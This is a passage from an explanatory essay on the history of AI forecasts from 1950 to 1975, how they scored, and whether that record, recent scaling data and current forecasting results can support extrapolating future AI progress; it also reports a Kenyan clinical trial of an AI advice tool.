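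The officers' work did improve. Expert reviewers read the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74 percent higher when the officer had AI Consult. The odds for the treatment plan were higher by almost the same amount. Part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because a program that comments on an officer's notes also encourages the officer to write more. The Leeds form had a similar effect.

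The reviewers examined 1,000 of the program's most serious warnings and rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the officers followed the warning completely in only 20 percent of these visits and ignored it in 23 percent. In 72 percent of the visits, the reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified. Much stronger models than GPT-4o are now available, but better advice alone would not change how officers respond to it.

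Shortliffe's "Good Advice is Not Enough" therefore applies even to a program without MYCIN's inconveniences. AI Consult barely lengthened visits. It cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about fifteen cents. This comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The trial might also have missed a real benefit for several reasons. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent. Penda already checked its officers' work regularly, so there may have been less to improve than elsewhere. Two weeks is too short to see the results of treating conditions such as high blood pressure. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefit is "much more challenging, particularly in everyday primary care".

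The program has stayed in use. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit, some months after the trial ended, in which AI Consult led a clinical officer named Njeri to examine an infant more closely. She heard a heart murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may require surgery. One case does not show that patients benefit on average, but a trial of fewer than 10,000 people could easily miss a benefit limited to rare cases like this one. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

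## Forecasts made between 1950 and 1975 and their outcomes

In 1970 the physician William Schwartz, who later helped build the Present Illness Program, forecast that computers would have an entirely new role in medicine by 2000. Several leading researchers of the period also forecast what computers would do by a given date, so their forecasts can be checked.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who designed the Logic Theorist, predicted in 1957 that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, gives this full wording. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) omits everything after "qualitative statements". The shortened forecast could hardly fail, because psychologists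 already stated most of their theories in words.

A forecast can be wrong about timing, if the event happens after the deadline, about method, if people reach the goal by a different route than the forecaster expected, or about adoption, if the technology works but people do not adopt it. Some forecasts are too vague to score, because people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether they came true.

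Several wordings in the table come from Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research and grant-making organization.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | In the imitation game, an interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the computer | About 2000 | Met by 2025 | Timing |
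| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Timing, method |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Met by 2026 at the latest | Timing |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics will accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Disputable | Too vague |
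| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | Did not happen | Adoption |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Still untrue in 2026 | Timing |
| Good, 1962 | Machines will design better machines and cause an "explosive development in science" | 1978 | Did not happen by then | Timing |
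| Samuel, 1963 | Computers will be "100 to 1000 times as fast" | 1984 | Correct | None |
| Samuel, 1963 | Computers will learn from experience and "converse freely with their masters" | 1984 | Did not happen by then | Timing |
| Bellman, 1965 | "within ten years, checkers will be a completely decidable game" | 1975 | Solved in 2007 | Timing |
| Minsky, 1967 | "within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1995 | Did not happen by then | Timing |
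| Schwartz, 1970 | Computers will act as "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect" | 2000 | True of a few narrow tasks | Adoption, partly too vague |

Apart from the forecasts about music and medicine, which are hard to score, the table contains nine forecasts about what AI or its researchers would achieve. None came true by its deadline. The only clear success in the table is a forecast about the speed of computers.

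### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. He expected that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50 percent from guessing.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the game with five-minute conversations. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, interrogators took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instruction, passed as human in 56 percent of games. GPT-4o, without a character to play, passed in only 21 percent, and interrogators were therefore right too often (79 percent of the time) for it to meet Turing's standard.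 The forecast took up to 75 years to come true instead of about 50.

Turing also thought that a billion bits of storage would be enough for the machine, that computers probably did not need to be faster, and that the main problem was writing the program. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which ordinary personal computers had by about 2000, but nobody then had a program that could win the game with that much storage. The programs that eventually won were far larger. The Llama model in the 2025 test had 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 trillion bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure.

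Turing was closer on method. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might write the whole program (1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion digits). He wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then teaching it. Language models also get most of their abilities from training, although they learn from huge collections of text rather than from a teacher who points things out and names them.

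In the same paragraph, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". The prediction is too vague to score because he did not specify the audience.

### The four forecasts of 1957

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of an address Simon gave on 14 November 1957, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, almost thirty years after that deadline. Simon and Newell based their forecasts on the progress of heuristic programs, which they thought solved problems much as people do. Deep Blue won largely by searching about 200 million positions a second, far more than any person can.

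Whether Simon and Newell's forecast about a theorem came true depends on what counts as "important". By 1974 a program by David Luckham had proved a few results that no one had proved by hand, but they were minor. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s and that some mathematicians might count as important. The results of November 2026 are certainly important. They include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI, and AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. People had formulated both statements long before, so a strict reader could object that the computer proved the theorems but did not discover them. Even on the most generous reading, the forecast came true decades late.

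The forecast about music was arguably already close to true when it was made. Simon reported in the address that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. The forecast did not specify how many critics had to agree or how much value was "considerable".

The forecast about psychology failed mainly because psychologists did not adopt the computer as a tool. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was sympathetic to the new ideas and owned a computer, but as late as 1969 it had not used the machine to simulate thinking. In 1965–66 the computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went on debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the comparison between minds and programs only after personal computers arrived in their laboratories in the late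 1970s, and Simon agreed. Even after the machines arrived, most theories in psychology did not become programs.

Simon and Newell's claims drew criticism at once. Simon had said in the address that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in 1958 that it was "irresponsible" to use such words about machines without defining them. Simon and Newell answered that they were using the words in exactly the sense that applies to people. They also expected machines to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future", a forecast that nobody can score because it has no date.

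In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon said he considered the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. That is defensible only if the ten-year deadline is ignored. A computer had beaten the chess champion by 1998, but without a deadline the forecast would have been of little use to someone deciding in 1957 what to build or pay for.

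### Checkers, paperwork and medicine

Seven years after criticizing Simon and Newell, Bellman made an overconfident forecast of his own. In a paper reprinted in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (Haworth, 2020), he called it "safe to predict" that checkers would be decidable within ten years, but it took 42 years.

Bellman's method held up better than his predicted timing. He noted that players can reverse some moves but not others. In a chess ending with only kings and pawns, a king can move back, but a pawn cannot, and nobody can undo a capture. The game therefore divides into layers. Within each layer only the two kings move, which allows at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions. A computer can solve the layers nearest the end of the game first and work backward. Bellman proposed dividing checkers into layers by the number of pieces left, and the University of Alberta group built its endgame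 database in much the same way. But the group also needed a vast search forward from the opening. Bellman had expected to simplify the problem by assuming that a player can recognize the result once there are five or more kings on the board.

He also forecast that computers "ten years or so" later could use the same techniques to handle chess endings with kings, pawns and other pieces. The forecast is hard to score because he did not say how many pawns or pieces. He was right not to promise more, and wrote that a rigorous treatment of the middle game in chess was as far away as ever.

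Arthur Samuel is the most useful forecaster of the period to study because he made many predictions at once and later assessed them himself. In a 1964 article, he described the world of 1984. In 1983, he found that he had been right about the hardware. Computers had become 100 to 1,000 times as fast and about 1,000 times cheaper, and they took up about a hundredth of the space. He had also foreseen that small personal computers would become widespread and that people would use them to reach large central stores of data.

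His forecasts about AI had failed. In 1963 he had expected researchers to work out within twenty years how to make computers learn from experience and how to talk with them in ordinary language. He now judged that he had been "completely wrong" and that these goals were nearly as far off as before, although there had been more good research than he expected. He had also predicted automatic translation of telephone calls, which he thought the equipment of 1983 could have done "if we only knew how". Phone makers introduced it in the 2020s, about forty years late.

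Samuel's forecasts allow an unusually clear comparison between hardware and software, because he made both sets at the same time and for the same year. One comparison cannot establish that hardware is always easier to predict, but it rules out the explanation that Samuel was simply a poor forecaster. He was also wrong about adoption, expecting libraries of printed books to disappear from the more advanced countries. When he made new predictions for the year 2000, he was specific about computers, including the memory of a home machine, but declined to say where AI research would be.

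Schwartz reviewed his forecast for medicine at the halfway point, in 1987, with Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, the source of the wording in the table. They still thought it possible that by 2000 "a range of programs will be available" that could greatly help physicians, but very unlikely much before then. This forecast was easier to meet because it required only that useful programs exist, while Schwartz's 1970 forecast of a new role for computers in medicine also required doctors to use them.

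By 2000 the revised forecast had partly come true, since diagnosis programs were on sale and computers routinely gave a first reading of electrocardiograms. But in trials diagnosis programs had rarely improved what doctors did, and most doctors did not consult one about a difficult case. The original forecast was wrong if "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect" is given its ordinary meaning.

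### Forecasts of general intelligence

In 1960 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do, a claim that is among the most quoted of the period. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate its boldness, because Simon added that people would keep some jobs, including rough manual work and services that need personal contact. However, Simon based this qualification on comparative advantage, the principle that people do the work at which they are least outperformed, even if machines are better at everything. The qualification therefore softens his forecast about employment but not the one about what machines could do.

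In 1962 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing, guessed that machines able to improve their own design would transform science in 1978, at a cost of 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million. In 1970 he moved the arrival of such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Good deserves credit for stating a margin of error, but no such machine had arrived by 2004, the end of his range.

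The boldest forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky should not count against him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. The reporter misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described Shakey doing things that, according to its builders, the reporter had never seen. But Minsky did write in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation, a less extreme forecast that was still wrong.

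### Researchers who gave late dates or none

Many researchers did not share this optimism. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore rejected the kind of date that Simon and Good had given. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that the respondents were roughly divided over whether the risk of an AI takeover was negligible or substantial.

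John McCarthy wrote in 1974 that nobody could estimate how far away human-level programs were, because researchers would almost certainly need conceptual breakthroughs before they even knew what programs to write. In April 1972 he had written that the goal might take five years or five hundred. This range fairly reflected how little was known, but since success did not come by 1977, nobody can prove it wrong before 2472. McCarthy may have been more optimistic earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec later claimed that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years.

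Claude Shannon, who had designed a chess program in 1950, was also cautious, but his forecasts were more informative. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple function and groups of components work together. In 1963 he expected remarkable progress in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but not much from simulated networks of nerve cells in that time. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The neural networks behind today's language models spread their functions over many simple units, although they run on digital computers. Shannon was nearly right about timing and method, but he gave few dates that could have proved him wrong.

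Researchers sometimes had self-interested reasons to be cautious about forecasting. In June 1972, ten men from AI research and related industries met in Italy to discuss the dangers of intelligent machines. They claimed that it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work. According to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, this claim was disingenuous and motivated partly by threats to their funding. Although bold forecasts can attract money, placing a development far in the future can help researchers avoid regulation and criticism.

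Forecasts could also be cautious about timing but wrong about method. After seeing Terry Winograd's work, Michie was certain in 1973 that a program would need a store of knowledge about the world to translate properly. He had in mind an explicit model like the one Winograd built into SHRDLU. The systems that now translate well learned from large amounts of text, and nobody wrote their knowledge down as facts and rules, though Michie could reply that they must have acquired it somehow.

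### Dreyfus's predictions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the period's best-known sceptic. He wrote a report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), and expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people grasp what matters in a situation without working through a list of possibilities, and that the programs of the time could not imitate this. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poorly argued, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

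Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Taken literally, as the optimists' forecasts were, many of these claims are false, since digital computers now recognize patterns and hold conversations. Muehlhauser reads them more narrowly, as claims about computers programmed with the methods of the time. On that reading, they held up well for language and vision but not for chess. Dreyfus thought that good players sense which part of the board matters before they calculate any moves, and that search could not replace this. Deep Blue beat the world champion using search and an evaluation function, both ideas from 1950.

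In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that existing programs could not play even amateur chess. When he lost a game in 1967 to Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, his opponents treated the loss as a refutation. His statement was a description of the programs of the time, not a forecast, and the game shows that it went out of date within two years. Dreyfus was a better guide than Simon to what AI would achieve by 1980, but he took less risk of being proved wrong because he gave no dates.

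Judging the sceptics by Dreyfus alone means choosing the best of them with hindsight, because others argued badly. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a theorem of mathematical logic, to argue that machines could not be intelligent. Muehlhauser objects that the same argument would apply to the brain. Taube also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers.

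### What reviews of the forecasts found

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and when experts disagree by decades, most of them must be wrong no matter when AI arrives. Their predictions also looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. In a later paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, they examined several famous predictions individually and, like Muehlhauser, found that Dreyfus had been right on many points.

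Collections of this kind are not random samples. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from one collection and found that 46, or 71 percent, came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (only five forecasts), a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Its compilers had ties to the same futurists, and other compilers might have found different forecasts.

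The famous predictions are also a biased sample. Most early AI papers did not predict the pace of progress, and a researcher who expected little for fifty years had less reason to write about it than one who expected a revolution. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 people in Michie's survey but only eleven other recorded predictions from before 1980. If the two groups disagreed, the famous forecasters would be in the minority.

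One weakness of this argument is that the survey took place in 1972, after several of the early forecasts had failed, so it cannot show what the same people would have said in 1957. A panel discussion in 1961 provides some evidence from between those dates. McCarthy told John Pierce, research director at Bell Laboratories, that Pierce's view of computers was "almost completely false" because it assumed they would not change. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Neither man persuaded Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

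The famous forecasts therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was, but some of its leaders did hold these views. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the forecasts himself after a few hours of talking to Simon and Minsky, and that more than forty hours of study would probably have brought him closer to Shannon and Pierce. By the mid-1970s the leaders had become more careful too. The collection that Muehlhauser examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. All three forecasters set their dates by projecting when growing computing power would match their estimates for the human brain.

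## Can future progress be extrapolated from this history?

*Extrapolation* means inferring a future value by continuing a past trend. If a child grew six centimetres in each of the last two years, extrapolation gives six for next year. That is a good forecast for an eight-year-old but not for a seventeen-year-old, who is likely to stop growing soon. The forecaster also has to know whether the process behind the trend will continue.

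Without a trend, a forecaster can use a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict it. An insurer who knows only that a driver is nineteen can use the accident rate of other nineteen-year-olds. But the same driver may also be a farmer and own a small car, and each of these classes has a different rate. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that do not define it as a frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from predicting many at once, where the problem is easier to manage. An insurer with a million drivers can check its classes against the accidents that follow, but a forecaster cannot do the same for the next 25 years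 of AI, which will happen only once.

People draw conclusions about AI's future from the years 1950 to 1975 in four main ways. They extrapolate from the progress of the programs or the hardware, or they treat the period's unused programs or its failed forecasts as a reference class.

### From checkers to medicine

The simplest argument compares what computers could do at two dates.

1. Computers were about to start playing checkers in 1950 and could advise on serious infections by 1975.
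2. Going from checkers to medical advice was a step of a certain size in capability.
3. Progress continues at its past pace.

Therefore the next 25 years will bring a step of about the same size.

The history in premise 1 is selective. In 1975, MYCIN had only 200 rules and had not yet undergone its blinded comparison with specialists. Programs had also not mastered checkers before researchers moved on to medicine, since Samuel's program lost to the champions. A defender can correctly reply that no program could do either task in 1950 and that programs could do both to some degree by 1975. This shows that there was progress, but not how much.

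Premise 2 requires a scale on which to measure the size of each step. Checkers programs were measured by their results against rated players, and MYCIN by its percentage of acceptable prescriptions. Nobody can convert one measure into the other. MYCIN was also not better than Samuel's program at every task, since it could not play checkers.

A defender might answer that researchers now put very different abilities on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores that 179 AI models had obtained on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They assumed that a score depends on the difference between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

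score = σ(α(C − D))

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when *C* and *D* are equal, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 73 percent on the easier one and 27 percent on the harder. A's capability is one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model B was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50 percent. B is therefore one unit more capable than A and should score 88 percent on the easier benchmark.

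This works only because A took both tests. If one program takes only checkers tests and another only medical tests, anyone can add ten to the medical program's capability and to the medical tests' difficulty without changing any predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*. The data would fit equally well with medical advice placed far above checkers on the scale, level with it or below it. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the tests would overlap enough. Samuel's program and MYCIN had no test in common.

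Even with a common scale, two measurements would not be enough to extrapolate from. Suppose computers scored 10 in 1950 and 30 in 1975. Those scores fit a straight line that rises 20 points every 25 years, but they also fit an exponential curve that triples over the same interval and a levelling curve that closes four-fifths of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 35.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Levelling curve |
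|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1975 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2000 | 50 | 90 | 34 |
| 2025 | 70 | 270 | 34.8 |

All three curves fit the record perfectly, yet the highest forecast for 2025 is nearly eight times the lowest. Halfway between the first two dates, the curves pass through about 20, 17 and 24, so one more score from that point, accurate to within a point, would have ruled out two of them.

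The assumption of a constant pace (premise 3) has a further problem, because the two achievements came from different methods. Samuel's program improved through search and by adjusting its own weights, whereas MYCIN improved when people wrote more rules. A trend can continue through a change of method, as the rise in addition speed did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but engineers could follow that trend because they had measured the same quantity on both kinds of machine.

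The argument is too vague for anyone to say whether its prediction for 1975 to 2000 came true, because progress in those years ranged from small to enormous depending on the task. Chess programs went from a rating of about 1750 to beating the world champion, while diagnosis programs made little difference to medical practice.

### From faster computers to better programs

Hardware provides what the argument from two snapshots lacks, a quantity that engineers have measured many times.

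1. Computing power has grown for decades and will go on growing.
2. Programs become more capable when they have more computing power.
3. The relation between the two is stable.

Therefore capability will grow steadily too.

The growth in premise 1 is real, but its recent rate may not last. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the computation used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Most of the increase must have come from using more chips for longer, because chips did not become thousands of times faster in two and a half years. That costs money, and no company can keep multiplying its spending at such a rate. One reply is that slower growth is still growth, and that computing power has already kept growing through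 several changes of technology. This supports a forecast that computing power will continue to grow, but not a forecast of how fast.

Premise 2 was false for MYCIN. On a computer a thousand times as fast, MYCIN would have applied the same 500 rules and recommended the same drugs, only faster. Better advice required more rules, and faster computers did little to speed up writing them. INTERNIST-I had the same limitation, since each of its disease profiles took about a week and a half of human work.

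The best-known reply is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (not the Sutton who tested the Leeds program). It describes a pattern he finds throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and this helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a rival method overtakes the program by using far more computation for search or learning. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because computing power changes little during a typical project, so adding knowledge seems the only way to improve.

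Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

Sutton chose these examples because they fit his argument, and he does not count cases in which built-in knowledge continued to work better. More computation also helps only if the method can use it. Samuel's weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 master moves, and further progress required a different method. But Sutton's account explains well why MYCIN's builders, who had the computers of one decade and a few years of funding, chose rules.

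Language models show how much learning has changed how programs acquire knowledge. In a 2018 lecture, quoted in Fortune's 2026 excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that such systems have a lot of linguistic knowledge that "wasn't put in by people". People did supply it indirectly, by writing the text from which the models learn. American Scientist notes that in statistical translation, a large collection of texts implicitly contains the information in grammars and dictionaries. With enough text, nobody has to state that information as rules, which removes the bottleneck that slowed MYCIN.

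Mertens and colleagues compared these models' training computation with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. Ten times as much computation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds). A model that answers 50 percent of the questions correctly would therefore be expected to answer 69 percent with ten times the computation, 83 percent with a hundred times and 91 percent with a thousand times.

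Computation accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models, but for only 32 percent of the variation among all 809 models. Two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they use computation. Computation is therefore a much better guide to what the best model of a given year can do than to what a model picked at random can do.

How stable the relation is (premise 3) depends on where improvements in method come from. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods would have produced about 0.3 units a year with no increase in computation. If that is right, a halt in the growth of computation would cut progress roughly in half. However, the 0.3 is very uncertain, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.5.

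Progress in methods may also depend on computation. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some better methods save much more computation in large models than in small ones. Two such changes could account for most of the measured progress in methods from 2017 to 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If companies stopped building larger models, much of the apparent progress in methods might stop too.

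The argument from faster hardware is much stronger now than it was in 1975, but its strength depends on evidence about the particular method in use, not on the history of 1950 to 1975. Researchers in MYCIN's time also knew that computers were getting faster, but they could not infer from this how quickly anyone would write rules.

### From programs that hardly anyone used

A more sceptical argument starts from what happened to the medical programs after their tests.

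1. Programs of the 1970s matched specialists and changed medicine very little.
2. Today's programs share the features that kept those programs out of use.
3. Programs with the same features will have the same fate.

Therefore today's programs will change little.

Premise 1 is true of MYCIN but not of every program of the time. Hospitals used computers to read millions of electrocardiograms. Outside medicine, Communications of the ACM describes how the idea behind expert systems returned in the 1990s as "business logic", after the older term had become an embarrassment, and how network security also came to rely on rules. A defender can reply that these programs took over routine work and did not give difficult advice, and the premise holds if it is restricted to programs that do give such advice.

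Today's programs have lost several of MYCIN's handicaps. A language model can read the notes a doctor has already typed instead of asking a long series of questions, and it is not confined to one specialty. But today's programs are arguably worse at explanation. MYCIN could display each rule it had used, whereas the calculations in deep-learning programs do not translate easily into reasons, as MYCIN's author, Shortliffe, observed in 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. He considers this unacceptable in a program that advises clinicians directly. Clinicians can also still ignore good advice, as many did in the Kenyan trial. So premise 2 is partly true in medicine.

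The strongest evidence against premise 3 comes from outside medicine, where people have adopted AI despite its opacity. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that people were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, which indicates that customers are using these programs outside the laboratory.

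A defender could still argue that AI is widely used but has had little effect, and Todd agrees that it has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far. This argument concerns the first few years after adoption, and the 1970s offer little help in assessing it because MYCIN was never adopted. MYCIN's history is most relevant to fields where a professional must approve each decision and mistakes can do serious harm.

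### From forecasts that failed

The last argument uses the forecasters themselves as the reference class.

1. The early optimists were wrong about when AI would reach its goals.
2. Today's optimists belong to the same class.
3. A forecast from a class with a poor record is probably wrong.

Therefore today's optimistic forecasts are probably wrong.

One objection to premise 1 is that many researchers of the time were cautious, and later writers remember the boldest ones. But some researchers were optimistic, and all nine scorable AI forecasts from those years missed their deadlines.

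Premise 2 has become much harder to defend because many recent forecasts have been too cautious. Most rows in the table come from Todd or from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, SWE-Bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software, and Cybench is a set of professional cybersecurity tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events.

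| Forecast | Forecasters | Expected | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-Bench Verified score, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
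| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most of a forecasting panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, but not yet formally validated | Todd |

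Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also missed that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, since both roughly double the odds of success.

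His review covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, including his own. But other records also show forecasters underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a tournament held in 2022. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 percent to what AI later achieved on four measures, and experts had given 24.6 percent. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. These forecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology, since they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

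*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from forecasting contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The boldest forecasts have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the boldest claims, so its 20 percent success rate does not apply to forecasters in general. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development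 within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Later data raised this to about 75 percent. Their predictions were too optimistic, but by much less than Simon's in 1960.

The choice of reference class can reverse the conclusion. One simple rule estimates the chance of another success by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of cases plus two. For the early forecasts, with no successes in nine, it gives 1/11, or 9 percent. In Epoch AI's survey, AI reached the expected score by the end of 2025 on four of five benchmarks, so the rule gives 5/7, or 71 percent. Quoting only the first figure assumes that today's forecasts resemble those of 1957. Neither figure is very reliable, partly because the five benchmarks tested many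 of the same abilities in the same year.

A defender of the argument can still reasonably reply that the recent successes were forecasts of one to three years, whereas the early forecasts covered ten to forty years, as do many current forecasts of general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and any particular view of long-term risks. A good record on next year's benchmarks therefore does not establish that a forecaster is right about 2040.

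This reply also weakens the opposite argument, that AI must be closer than forecasters think because they have been too cautious lately. As for premise 3, the poor record of a class of forecasts justifies wide margins of error, but it does not justify ignoring specific evidence about a particular forecast, such as a measured trend that Simon and Newell did not have.

### A forecaster in 1975

A forecaster in 1975 who had seen MYCIN might have expected progress to consist of more rules in more subjects. For about ten years this forecast would have looked excellent. PUFF and other rule-based programs appeared, and in the early 1980s expert systems attracted enormous public interest. Shortliffe recalls that large companies set up AI groups and that manufacturers built computers specially for LISP. The forecaster would also have been right that rules work best in narrow subjects and that computers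 would become much cheaper.

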